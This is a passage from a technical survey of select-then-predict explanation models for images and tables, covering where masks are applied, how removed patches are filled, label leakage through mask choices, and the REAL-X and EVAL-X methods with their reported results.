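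There is little evidence yet on how much the two-dimensional penalty helps. Senetaire et al. and Jethani et al. both suggest smoother masks as future work. Dai and Goebel use no contiguity term, so their selector can scatter its patches. P2P gets some contiguity from its regions and also learns which regions tend to belong together. It gives each region a short vector, and regions with similar vectors are more likely to be selected or left out together, even if they don't touch.

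### The two networks

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a position vector that records where the patch was. Its attention layers then mix information between patches, so each patch's final vector also reflects the rest of the image, which a selector needs. Dai and Goebel convert each final vector into two logits, one for selecting the patch and one for leaving it out. Their predictor is a second vision transformer of the same size.

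The common alternative pairs a U-Net selector with a convolutional predictor. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. The U-Net shrinks the image step by step to gather context, then enlarges it again, so it can output one selection probability per pixel or block. For the face photographs, Senetaire and colleagues' U-Net outputs a 32-by-32 map, with each value covering a four-by-four block. The predictor is an ordinary classifier with four stages of convolutions. The two networks can have different architectures as long as they use the same units.

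### Where to apply the mask

Dai and Goebel's predictor processes an image in this order:

1. Cut the image into patches and turn each one into a vector.
2. Multiply each vector by its mask value, one or zero.
3. Add the position vectors.
4. Run the attention layers and output a label.

The exclusion guarantee holds because step 2 comes before any mixing between patches. In a convolutional predictor, the mask has to be applied to the pixels, before the first layer.

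Many models that highlight image regions apply the mask much later. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) call this late masking in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. It leaks information in the same two ways as attention on text. The foreground values already contain information from the background, and soft masks give every location some weight.

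Their results on the Waterbirds dataset show how much the position of the mask matters. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The hardest test images reverse this pairing, so a classifier that relies on the background fails on them. Late masking reached 84.0% accuracy on the hardest group, and early masking reached 97.2%. Both used the true outline of each bird as the mask, so poor selection can't explain the difference.

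Aniraj and colleagues enforce early masking inside the attention layers. They add minus infinity to the attention score of any pair that includes an unselected patch. The softmax then gives that pair a weight of exactly zero, so no information passes to or from the patch.

The predictor can detect the mask under both forms of early masking. In Dai and Goebel's model, a blank patch enters the attention layers as only a position vector, which the predictor can learn to distinguish from a patch with content. In Aniraj and colleagues' method, the selected patches keep their positions, so the predictor can infer which ones are missing. The selector can therefore still signal the label through its choice of patches, as it can with text.

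Late masking comes from an older line of work on visual attention. Aniraj and colleagues trace spatial attention back to efforts to save computation by processing only part of an image, before it spread to captioning and visual reasoning. "Hard" attention either selects a region or leaves it out, so it has the same gradient problem as any yes-or-no choice. "Soft" attention gives every region a weight and trains with ordinary backpropagation, and most later models use it. *Interpreting Image Classifiers by Generating Discrete Masks* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2022) returned to hard choices to explain an existing classifier. Its selector outputs a probability map and samples a mask from it. The classifier then scores the masked image, and the score-function estimator updates the selector, with the classifier's gradients as extra input to narrow the search. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*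 (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as a sign that the 2016 framework could extend to images. The work only partly supports that claim because, as with L2X, the classifier being explained normally receives the whole image.

### Accuracy on a 15% budget

Dai and Goebel ran the most direct test of the 2016 design on images. They trained vision transformers of three sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, using its 20 broad classes instead of its 100 narrow ones. The selector could use about 15% of the 196 patches. For comparison, they trained BERT models of three sizes on film reviews with a 10% budget. Each figure is an average over ten runs with different seeds. The last column gives the results when a small model also learned from a large one.

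| Data | Network | Full input (%) | Rationale only (%) | Rationale only, with teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Base | 98.4 | 96.4 | – |
| | Small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| | Tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | Base | 94.7 | 83.0 | – |
| | Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| | Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |
| Film reviews | Base | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
| | Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
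| | Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |

Without a teacher, the base model loses 2 points on CIFAR-10 and the tiny one loses 17, although the two are almost equally good on full images. On film reviews, the base model loses 0.2 points and the smallest loses 1.4. A few words such as "dreadful" are often enough to classify a review, whereas recognising an object usually takes several patches. On a task with 20 classes, even the base model loses nearly 12 points, and Dai and Goebel suspect that 15% of the image is too little to tell that many classes apart.

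They also varied the budget on CIFAR-10, without a teacher:

| Target share of patches | 5% | 15% | 25% | 45% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 91.5 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| Small | 70.3 | 88.9 | 93.3 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| Tiny | 63.4 | 79.7 | 87.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 96.8 |

The small model needs about 45% of the patches to match what the base model achieves with 15%. So a small model may need a large budget because its selector is bad at finding the evidence, rather than because the evidence is spread across the image.

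CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and Dai and Goebel enlarged them to 224 by 224 to fit the pretrained networks. Each patch of 16 by 16 enlarged pixels therefore covers only about 2.3 original pixels on each side. The whole rationale covers roughly 154 of the 1,024 original pixels, in fragments too small for a person to recognise individually. The experiments show that the method can train on 196 patches, but they give less evidence about whether the rationales would be readable on ordinary photographs, where a patch might contain an ear or a wheel.

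### Learning selections from a larger model

The teacher results come from a method that Dai and Goebel call REKD. It builds on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Here the teacher is a trained select-then-predict model, and the student imitates both its selections and its predictions. The student minimises

α · L_own + (1 − α) · [ λ_R · Σ KL(teacher's soft mask, student's soft mask) + τ² · KL(teacher's prediction, student's prediction) ]

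L_own is the ordinary objective, made up of the prediction loss and the length penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. The sum runs over all patches. Dai and Goebel set α to 0.3 and λ_R to 0.5.

Both divergences use the same temperature τ as the Gumbel-softmax, which falls from 5 to 0.1 during training. Suppose the teacher's logit for selecting a patch is 4 higher than its logit for leaving it out, and the student's two logits are equal. Ignoring the random noise, the teacher's soft value is 0.69 at temperature 5, and the divergence is 0.07. At temperature 0.1, the soft value is practically 1 and the divergence is 0.69. The teacher's selections therefore constrain the student weakly early in training, while it is still exploring, and more strongly later. The prediction term is multiplied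 by τ² because a high temperature shrinks its gradients. The mask term doesn't need this factor, because the student's own selection gradients shrink in the same way.

On CIFAR-10, the teacher recovers 7.9 of the 9.2 points that the small model lost, and 13.9 of the tiny model's 17.1. It also makes training far more consistent, reducing the tiny model's standard deviation between runs from 5.4 points to 0.3. On CIFAR-100, it recovers at most about half of the lost points, as expected from a teacher with only 84.8% accuracy. On film reviews, students with a teacher outperform classifiers of the same size that read the full text.

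Dai and Goebel then removed parts of the method to find out where the gain came from.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Small | Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 88.9 | 79.7 |
| Teacher of the student's own size | 91.1 | 82.0 |
| Large teacher, predictions only | 70.2 | 65.0 |
| Large teacher, selections only | 96.7 | 93.0 |
| Large teacher, both | 96.8 | 93.6 |

Nearly all the gain comes from imitating the teacher's selections. Imitating only its predictions works worse than training without a teacher. The small model can evidently classify well from 15% of the patches once it learns which ones to use, so most of its original loss came from difficulty finding those patches rather than from the 15% limit.

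It is less clear why the teacher's selections work so well. They may contain the best visual evidence, or their positions may partly reveal the label, in which case the student would learn the same signal. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure accuracy within the budget. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that select-then-predict models can learn to signal the label through their selections. They argue that a validated teacher limits the student's ability to develop its own signals, but this depends on how the teacher is validated.

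### What replaces the removed patches

A predictor usually needs an input of fixed size, so something has to fill the parts of the image that were removed. Black pixels are the simplest choice, but they can mislead a network that wasn't trained on them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, ordinary photographs with patches blacked out. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which look like a grid of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, its wrong predictions were mostly unrelated to what was still visible. The researchers call this effect missingness bias.

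A vision transformer is a cleaner option because it processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. In the same experiments, a small vision transformer mostly kept its original prediction when patches were dropped. When the prediction did change, the new one was usually close in meaning to the original.

A transformer has the advantage only if the patches are dropped. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans and then blacked out patches instead of dropping them. In one scan, covering irrelevant areas changed the model's answer from "tumour" to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Across the dataset, the errors leaned consistently towards "healthy", which is the more dangerous direction for anyone using masked scans to check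 a diagnosis.

A jointly trained predictor adapts to blanks because it receives them from the start. Jain, Salman and colleagues found that retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed greatly reduced the bias. The problem remains when the predictor is a fixed classifier, as in Yuan, Cai and colleagues' method. It may also affect the first steps of joint training, when a predictor pretrained on whole images gives the selector misleading feedback.

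Dropping patches makes gradient-based training harder than multiplying them by zero. When the model multiplies a patch by zero, backpropagation can still calculate how the loss would change if the mask value rose, so the selector gets a gradient for patches it didn't choose. A dropped patch gives no gradient. The score-function estimator doesn't need one, so it works with dropped patches, though with its usual high variance.

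Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal for classifiers that cannot be retrained. It leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear formula, Wz + b, to its output scores z. Training adjusts W and b so that the corrected answer for a partly blacked-out image matches the original answer for the whole image. Every local minimum of this training problem is also a global one, and with two classes there are only six numbers to learn. MCal reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, often as well as methods that need more computation. It worked better with a separate correction for each share of missing input.

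However, MCal can't restore evidence. In some of its training images, the black patches cover the tumour but the target is still "tumour", so the correction partly learns how common each answer is. That may be acceptable for removing an overall bias towards "healthy", but it is a poor basis for judging whether a particular selection contains enough evidence.

### Filling the gaps with plausible content

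Another approach replaces the missing pixels with realistic ones. Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used a network that paints in missing areas and improved three existing explanation methods with it. Senetaire and colleagues built the idea into a select-then-predict model called LEX, which works in four steps:

1. The selector draws a mask.
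2. A separate model draws values for the unselected pixels, using only the selected ones as a guide.
3. The predictor classifies the completed image.
4. LEX repeats this with new draws and averages the predicted probabilities.

Statisticians call this multiple imputation. One filled-in image might contain an invented detail that suggests a class, but averaging over many versions reduces the effect of any one such detail. The exclusion guarantee still holds because the filled-in values depend only on the selected pixels and the mask. If the filling is convincing, the predictor finds it much harder to tell which pixels were missing, so the mask becomes a poor way to pass on the label.

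One simple filling model groups the training images into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the selected pixels, and copies the missing pixels from a random image in that cluster. Each pixel is either kept or replaced, so LEX needs hard masks during training. Senetaire and colleagues estimate the gradients with a variant of REBAR.

LEX was tested on images that place a handwritten digit next to a picture of a piece of clothing, in random order, with the digit as the label. The clothing contains no information about the label, so any pixel selected from that side is an error. The digit's strokes make up about 10% of the combined image, by the paper's estimate. When selecting around that share of the pixels, LEX chose fewer from the clothing side than versions that replaced unselected pixels with a constant, and its accuracy was close to the 97% of a classifier given the full image.

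With a 5% budget and a constant fill value of −1, the selected pixels traced the shape of the digit on both sides of the image. With constant fill values of 1 or 3, they seemed to form a negative of the digit on the correct side. In both cases, the selector appears to have encoded the answer in the shape of its selection instead of selecting evidence. The predictor had trained on random masks, which Jethani and colleagues proposed as a safeguard against such signals, but this did not prevent them. With multiple imputation, the selections depended much less on how the gaps were filled.

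Multiple imputation lost its advantage on photographs of faces, where the task was to detect a smile and the correct area was a box around the mouth. It performed about as well as constant filling, and the value of the constant hardly mattered. This may be because Senetaire and colleagues trained the predictor first and then froze it for the faces, whereas the selector and predictor could adapt to each other in most versions for the digits. A frozen predictor can't learn a code from the selector, so there was less for multiple imputation to prevent. The larger units may also have left the selector less room for drawing.

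| Filling | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Joint training with straight-through gradients | The predictor can read the mask from the blanks |
| Dropped patches | Vision transformers, including ones that never trained on blanks | No gradient for unselected patches |
| Corrected outputs (MCal) | Fixed classifiers | Can't restore missing evidence |
| Multiple imputation | Tasks where the mask might give away the label | Needs a filling model and several passes |

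Multiple imputation is also hardest to do well on large photographs, where it would be most useful. A simple mixture model can complete a handwritten digit, but a large photograph needs a strong generative model, which may add artefacts of its own.

### Larger photographs and medical images

Recent models use full-sized photographs and mostly change how the selector chooses its units. In Aniraj and colleagues' model, iFAM, the selector divides the image into a background and a few foreground parts, such as a bird's head or wing. The parts are the same for every class. A hard mask then passes only the foreground patches to the predictor. iFAM also trains the selector to form coherent parts, because a selector trained only on the classification loss may select background that happens to predict the label.

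On Waterbirds, iFAM reached 97.0% accuracy on the hardest group, close to the 97.2% with true outlines. Aniraj and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs that includes versions with the background replaced by one from another image. Swapping a suitable background for a random one lowered iFAM's accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 points for DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer of the same size that uses the whole image. On the original photographs, iFAM was slightly less accurate than DINOv2, at 97.5% against 98.1%.

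Named parts also let people correct the model after training. If one part repeatedly covers an irrelevant object, a user can exclude that part for the whole dataset, and the predictor will never receive it. Ordinary patches don't allow this, because patch 57, for example, covers something different in every image.

The clearest medical example is still Jethani and colleagues' 2021 work on chest X-rays, which used 5,600 images labeled either normal or as showing an enlarged heart. A U-Net selected blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and DenseNet121, a convolutional network, made the prediction. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a good rationale should include the edges of both. Several jointly trained models came within five percentage points of the full-image accuracy of 78% without selecting those edges, because their selections encoded the label.

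Some newer medical models are similar but do not use hard selection. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that scores each patch separately. The most influential patches form a lung-shaped area, which is reassuring, but patches at the margins still contribute to the answer. *PatchGen* (2026) presents a model that learns a soft weight for each patch and pushes low weights towards zero. It also doesn't guarantee that low-weight patches have no effect on the answer.

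PatchGen's design addresses a problem with fixed budgets. A tumour may fill an entire microscope image of tissue, and a selector limited to 15% of the image would have to leave out most of the evidence. PatchGen sets no limit, so it can select every patch.

P2P adapts the budget to each image while keeping hard masks. During training, it draws a random budget between 5% and 100% for each image and gives it to the selector as an input, so one model learns to work at every budget. To classify a new image, it starts with a small budget and raises it in steps until the predictor reaches a confidence level chosen by the user. This stopping rule depends only on how confident the predictor is, not on which class it favours. Vandenhirtz and Vogt avoid fixing the class in advance because the final answer would then no longer come from the selected regions alone. Difficult images get larger rationales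 than easy ones, but this depends on well-calibrated confidence. An overconfident predictor would stop the process too early and make the evidence look simpler than it is.

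## How the mask can give away the label

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST, the standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and it classified the digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. A network that read all 784 pixels reached 97.8%.

No single pixel contains enough evidence to identify a digit. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes the selected pixel as part of the black background. The pixel's position identifies the digit, because the selector processes the whole image, recognises a seven, and selects a pixel at a position that the predictor has learned to associate with sevens.

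This is label leakage, in which the selector encodes the label in its choice of units. The exclusion guarantee still holds because the values of the other 783 pixels never reach the predictor, but the predictor doesn't need them to predict the label.

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for explanation methods that receive the true label as an input and can therefore hide the evidence against it. If such a method drops "denies" from "denies chest pain" in a hospital note, a patient with a 55% chance of readmission may appear to have an 80% chance. The L2X selector doesn't receive the true label when it classifies a new image, so it has to work out the label from the image before its mask can give it away.

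### Why training rewards a code

Jethani and colleagues proved that this behaviour is optimal under the joint training objective when the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than units. The best solution then selects at most one unit.

Recall that training maximises log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · R(s), where q is the predictor's probability for the correct label and R grows with the size of the selection. The idea of the proof is to build a code and show that nothing beats it:

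1. Assign a different unit to each class, such as pixel 1 to the digit zero and pixel 2 to the digit one.
2. The selector works out the class from the full input and selects only the unit assigned to it.
3. The predictor looks up which unit is present and gives the matching class a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, the highest value the first term can take.
4. A mask with two or more units can't improve on that, and it has a larger penalty.

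The argument requires networks flexible enough to learn the code and a predictor that can tell a selected unit from a blank one. It does not depend on what the selected unit contains.

Suppose an honest selector needs 50 pixels to give the correct digit a probability of 0.95, and λ is 0.01 per pixel. Its score is −0.05 − 0.50 = −0.55, while the code, which uses one pixel, scores −0.01. Raising λ, the usual way to get a shorter rationale, widens the gap because the honest selector is penalized for 49 more pixels than the code.

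An empty mask has no penalty, so it can stand for one of the classes. BASE-X did something like this, selecting a few pixels or none for images of ones and sevens. It is the jointly trained baseline that Jethani and colleagues built to match their own method's optimisation.

Labels are rarely certain in practice, and Jethani and colleagues cover noisy labels in a separate lemma. The selector still has an incentive to use the mask as a code, because it can encode its best estimate of the label. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, choosing one of 784 positions is enough to communicate a probability in steps of about 0.13 percentage points.

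A mask that selects one pixel out of 784 can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits of information, while identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The code doesn't need to be exact, because each digit can be assigned a region of about 78 pixels, any of which would identify it. Masks made of larger units can still carry more than enough information to encode the label. One patch out of 196 carries 7.6 bits, and a choice of 29 patches, about 15% of them, can carry roughly 115.

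Joint training can plausibly produce the code without anyone designing it. Early in training, the selector may happen to pick pixels near the top edge slightly more often for sevens. The predictor does better if it uses this pattern, and the selector then gets a better score for producing it more consistently. The lemma only concerns the optimum, not how training reaches it.

Ordinary model selection can make label leakage worse. Jethani and colleagues tried several budgets for each method on MNIST and kept the smallest one whose accuracy stayed within five percentage points of the full-image network's. Using this sensible rule for finding concise rationales, they selected a budget of one pixel for L2X from options that went up to 200, because the choice of a single pixel can encode the label as well as a larger selection can.

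### Why fixed positions may make it easier

A given pixel has the same position in every image, and a patient's height is in the same column for every row of a table. Puli and colleagues describe a selector that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither feature is evidence for the diagnosis, but a predictor can learn that a visible height means pneumonia and a visible hair colour means a cold.

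In text, the word at a given position varies from one input to the next. The twelfth word of one beer review might be "amber" and the twelfth word of the next might be "the", and a short review may have no fortieth word to select. A predictor that averages its word vectors can't use positions. Text allows other codes, such as the word counts in Zheng and colleagues' construction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector that outputs a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. But such a code works only if the text contains the right words or punctuation, whereas all 784 positions are available in every image.

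The predictor's architecture should matter too. The MNIST predictor was a plain network with separate weights for every pixel, so a single strong weight could link a position to a digit. A vision transformer receives a position vector with every patch, which makes positions just as easy to read. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so absolute position should be harder for it to use. But the chest X-ray results below show that this is no real protection, because the mask needs to convey only one bit to distinguish two classes.

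This reasoning is based only on how the networks are built. Nobody seems to have compared leakage on text and images under otherwise equal conditions.

### REAL-X: a predictor that never learns the code

A code needs two parties. Jethani and colleagues break it by preventing the predictor from learning anything from the selector's choices. Their method, REAL-X, repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
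2. For each image, toss a fair coin for every pixel and keep the pixels that come up heads.
3. Update the predictor so that it gives the correct labels a higher probability on these randomly masked images.
4. Let the selector draw its own mask for each image, and show the result to the predictor.
5. Update only the selector, rewarding masks that lead to a high probability for the correct label and charging λ for each selected pixel. The gradients come from REBAR.

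One can also finish training the predictor before starting on the selector, which performed about as well.

The coin tosses don't depend on the image, so the pattern of visible pixels carries no information about the label in step 3. The predictor can at best estimate how likely each label is given the values of the visible pixels. If the selector later marks one background pixel to signal a seven, the predictor hasn't learned to associate that choice with a seven, and the selector gets a poor score. To improve its score, the selector has to choose pixels whose values are informative about the label.

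Separating the two updates should also prevent the interlocking that Yu and colleagues describe, because the predictor can't overfit to an early bad selection. But the predictor's task is now much harder, because it has to handle any subset of the pixels rather than only the masks its selector produces, as in joint training.

Joint training also tends to leave out control-flow features, the ones that determine which other features matter. REAL-X addresses this problem too. Other fixes keep joint training but add a second selector trained to mislead the predictor.

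### An independent evaluator for digits

EVAL-X uses the same idea to test a model's selections. It scores them with a separate predictor that was trained on randomly masked inputs and had no part in making them. If the model's own predictor does well on the selections and the separate one does badly, the selections may contain a code that only the model's own predictor has been trained to read.

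Jethani and colleagues trained four methods on 60,000 MNIST images and tested them on 10,000.

| Method | Own accuracy (%) | Evaluator's accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 84.6 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 42.8 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 35.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 7.1 |

L2X's own predictor has the best accuracy, but its selections are almost useless to any other predictor. Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. REAL-X's selections looked sensible, following a digit's strokes or covering areas that distinguish it from other digits. The comparison between REAL-X and BASE-X is the most informative because they use the same kind of gradients and the same penalty, and differ mainly in whether the predictor learns from the selector's masks.

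The INVASE result is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues observed that it selected much the same pixels for every digit, which they attributed to poor optimisation with so many units. If the pixels were exactly the same for every image, they couldn't encode the label, and the whole 43-point gap would have to come from the evaluator predicting poorly from those pixels. Small variations between images might still encode the label, so the gap probably reflects both effects.

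REAL-X also shows a seven-point gap between its own predictor and the evaluator, although both learned from the same kind of random masks and should in principle agree. A likely reason is that the selector found masks on which REAL-X's predictor happens to give the right answer because of quirks specific to that predictor.

### Chest X-rays and two radiologists

Jethani and colleagues used an evaluator in their chest X-ray experiment too, where a convolutional predictor had to detect enlarged hearts. They also showed two expert radiologists 50 test images with the four methods' selections in random order. The radiologists judged which selections provided enough information for a diagnosis and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4, with ties allowed.

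| Method | Own accuracy (%) | Evaluator's accuracy (%) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 75.0 | 70.3 | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 74.3 | 51.7 | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 74.3 | 52.3 | 2.85 |
| L2X | 75.0 | 54.0 | 3.57 |

The methods are indistinguishable by their own accuracy, because the difference between 75.0% and 74.3% is only two of the 300 test images. Under the evaluator, they differ clearly: the three jointly trained methods are close to chance, while REAL-X loses fewer than five points. Chance is about 50% here because about half of the X-rays in the data show an enlarged heart.

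An average rank of 1.08 means that the radiologists put REAL-X first, or tied for first, almost every time. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the evaluator. REAL-X selected blocks around the margins of the heart, where a doctor would look. But only two people judged 50 images, and a selection can look medically sensible without being the reason for the model's answer. The radiologists' ranking of the other three methods also doesn't match the evaluator's scores, since L2X has the highest score of the three but the radiologists ranked it last.

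### Random masks are almost never sparse

REAL-X and EVAL-X both depend on a network that can predict from any selection, but masks drawn by fair coin tosses vary very little in size. For an image with 784 pixels, the average mask shows 392 pixels, with a standard deviation of √(784 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 14. About 95% of masks show between 365 and 419 pixels.

REAL-X trained for 500 passes through 60,000 images, with 30 million random masks in total. The sparsest mask probably showed about 316 pixels, or 40% of the image. A 15% selection shows 118, nearly 20 standard deviations below the average for the random masks.

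| Input | Units | Usual number shown | 15% of units | Chance of exactly that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow table | 11 | 2–9 | 2 | 2.7% |
| Digit in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels | 49 | 18–31 | 7 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Photograph in patches | 196 | 84–112 | 29 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Digit in single pixels | 784 | 365–419 | 118 | 7 × 10⁻⁹⁴ |

The chance that a random training mask keeps exactly one pixel is about 8 × 10⁻²³⁴. L2X's single-pixel selections were therefore unlike anything EVAL-X saw in training, and the 11.4% score doesn't prove much by itself. The case against L2X is still solid, because it isn't plausible that one background pixel can identify a digit 96% of the time. Intermediate scores need more caution, since an evaluator may give a small but legitimate selection a low score simply because it wasn't trained on small selections.

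Researchers can check this directly on a table with few features. Jethani and colleagues compared their evaluator with 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of 11 features. An image with 784 pixels has far too many subsets to train a separate model for each.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) notes that an evaluator is hard to train to its optimum on randomly chosen features, especially when there are many features. *Hide&Seek* adds that REAL-X's predictor must be flexible enough to predict well from any subset of features, which is difficult because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features.

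The coins that choose the mask's pixels don't have to be fair. A mask can't encode the label if it is independent of the image and the label, and a mask that shows 5% of the pixels can be just as independent as one that shows half. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues only require that every subset has some chance of appearing. Fair coins meet that condition in theory, since each of the 10²³⁶ masks has a tiny probability, but training will never sample most of them.

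A better way to sample masks is to draw the number of visible pixels first, then choose that many pixels at random. If every number from 0 to 784 is equally likely, 30 million masks include about 38,000 of each size. Each pixel is then the only visible one in about 49 masks, and 15% of all masks show 15% of the pixels or fewer. P2P similarly uses random budgets. A builder who already knows the budget could sample more masks close to that size.

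The shape of the training masks may also matter. A random 15% of pixels is scattered across the whole image, whereas a selector with a contiguity penalty picks compact regions. Adding randomly placed rectangles to the training masks would cover such regions without revealing the label. The masks must not copy the selector's actual choices for each image, because they would then encode the label again. These suggestions follow from the arithmetic and still need to be tested against masks drawn by fair coin flips in the MNIST comparison.

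### The value that fills the gaps

Training on random masks creates another difficulty besides sparsity, because neural networks are poor at learning functions with sudden jumps. Senetaire and colleagues cite earlier work on missing data, which found that the ideal predictor has such jumps when a constant replaces the missing values. For example, if zero marks a hidden measurement, an input of 0.001 means "measured, and close to zero", while an input of 0 means "unknown", and the right answer can be quite different for the two.

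Jethani and colleagues recommend a fill value that never occurs in the data, so that a blank can't be mistaken for a real value. Senetaire and colleagues note that the experiments in that paper used zero, which is an ordinary value. They also tried a range of constants on synthetic tables with features centred on zero, and the results were much worse when the constant was outside the range from −1 to 1. A value that never occurs in the data may therefore work worse in practice, even though it is cleaner in theory.

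Their own remedy is multiple imputation, which did better than random-mask training on the two-panel digit images. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* describes a variant that needs less computation and fills each removed pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours.

*Hide&Seek* goes back to joint training and relies on the filling alone. It blends each feature with a random value:

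z = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

Here x is the feature's real value, x̂ is a value of the same feature drawn at random from the data, and m is a soft mask value between 0 and 1. The predictor therefore has no special blank value to recognise. On a test with only threes and eights, five explanation methods all reached at least 99.1% accuracy, but only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left-hand arcs, which an eight has and a three lacks.

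That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from inspecting example images, and the soft mask doesn't provide the exclusion guarantee. Drawing each pixel separately also ignores its neighbours. In a photograph, the result would look like noise, and a predictor could probably learn to detect the noisy areas and infer the mask from them.

*Hide&Seek* argues that leakage is impossible in an ideal version of the method, where masks are hard and replacement values are drawn to fit the selected ones. Its proof treats the selection as fixed, but the selector chooses it based on the input.

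In a simple example, the input is two fair coin tosses that are independent of the label, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The selector keeps one coin, and a fresh toss replaces the other. When the label is 1, the selector keeps a coin showing heads if there is one. When the label is 0, it keeps a coin showing tails if there is one. The kept coin then matches the label three times out of four. The predictor can't tell which coin is original, but two heads now make label 1 more likely and two tails make label 0 more likely, so it can be right 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

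In this example, the mask reveals the label even though the filling is perfect. The paper acknowledges the underlying problem for one alternative way of generating replacements, but it also applies to the ideal version. A predictor trained on random masks would resist this code because it would have learned that neither coin predicts the label. Combining independent masks with realistic filling therefore looks safer than using either alone.

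### When the budget is too tight

Even a well-trained evaluator can reward a selection that leaves out something important. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, two showing a colour and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour determined which of the two animal patches set the label. They allowed REAL-X to select only one patch.

REAL-X selected the relevant animal in every image. To find that animal, the selector had to use the colour, which it then left out of the selection. The choice between the upper and the lower animal reveals the colour, so the selection again carries information that its contents don't. The rarity of sparse masks can't explain the result this time, because with four patches, fair coin flips produce masks that show exactly one patch a quarter of the time.

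The one-patch budget causes this problem. Selecting two patches, the colour and the relevant animal, would fully explain the label. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score doesn't have this problem, but no one-patch selection can reach that score here. A builder who sees REAL-X's accuracy fall well below that of the full-input model should therefore try a larger budget before trusting the rationales.

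### Selecting for the evaluator

Hsia and colleagues tried to get good EVAL-X scores with selections that merely encode a classifier's answer. They used film reviews, on which the classifier was 92.5% accurate. Their first method takes only the answer from the classifier, then selects the words in the review that are most typical of that class in the training data.

| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
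|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 92.4 |

Detection was defined as a drop of more than 10% from the classifier's accuracy, so the method goes undetected at ten words or more. It closely resembles the disguised black box of Zheng and colleagues, which also decides first and then picks words that match the decision.

EVAL-X tests whether the contents of a selection support the answer, and here they do, since "dreadful" suggests a bad review. It can't test whether the classifier reached its answer because of the selected words, so whether this case counts as a failure of EVAL-X depends on what one wants from it.

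The second method is more worrying for REAL-X users. A selector with access to the evaluator can search the review for any single word that makes the evaluator give the desired answer. Hsia and colleagues also did this without access, by training four imitations of the evaluator and taking their majority vote. This version escaped detection on accuracy from 50 words. REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor with the same kind of training as EVAL-X, so the selector could similarly exploit that predictor's quirks. The final evaluator should at least start from a different random seed and play no part in training or tuning.

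Jethani and colleagues also warn about using EVAL-X to choose among jointly trained models. Joint training reaches its optimum when the mask encodes the label, so a jointly trained model that scores well on EVAL-X probably hasn't finished learning to encode it.

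## Building the model for tables

In a table, each row describes one case, such as a patient or a loan application, and the model selects columns. The columns that matter can differ from row to row. *Context-Aware Feature Selection and Classification* (Wang and Bilgic, 2023) gives the example of a loan officer who decides one application on income and credit score and another on the number of missed payments. Ordinary feature selection picks one set of columns for the whole table.

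Both networks can be small. For a table with 11 columns, Jethani and colleagues used a selector with three hidden layers and a predictor with two, each 200 units wide. The selector outputs one probability per column.

Most tables have far fewer units than an image. Eleven columns allow 2,048 masks, and 23 columns allow about 8.4 million. A number of columns makes a more sensible budget than a percentage, because 15% of 11 columns is less than two. Labels can still leak with so few units, because the choice of one column out of 11 can carry about 3.5 bits and a yes-or-no label needs only one bit.

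### Order, groups and correlated columns

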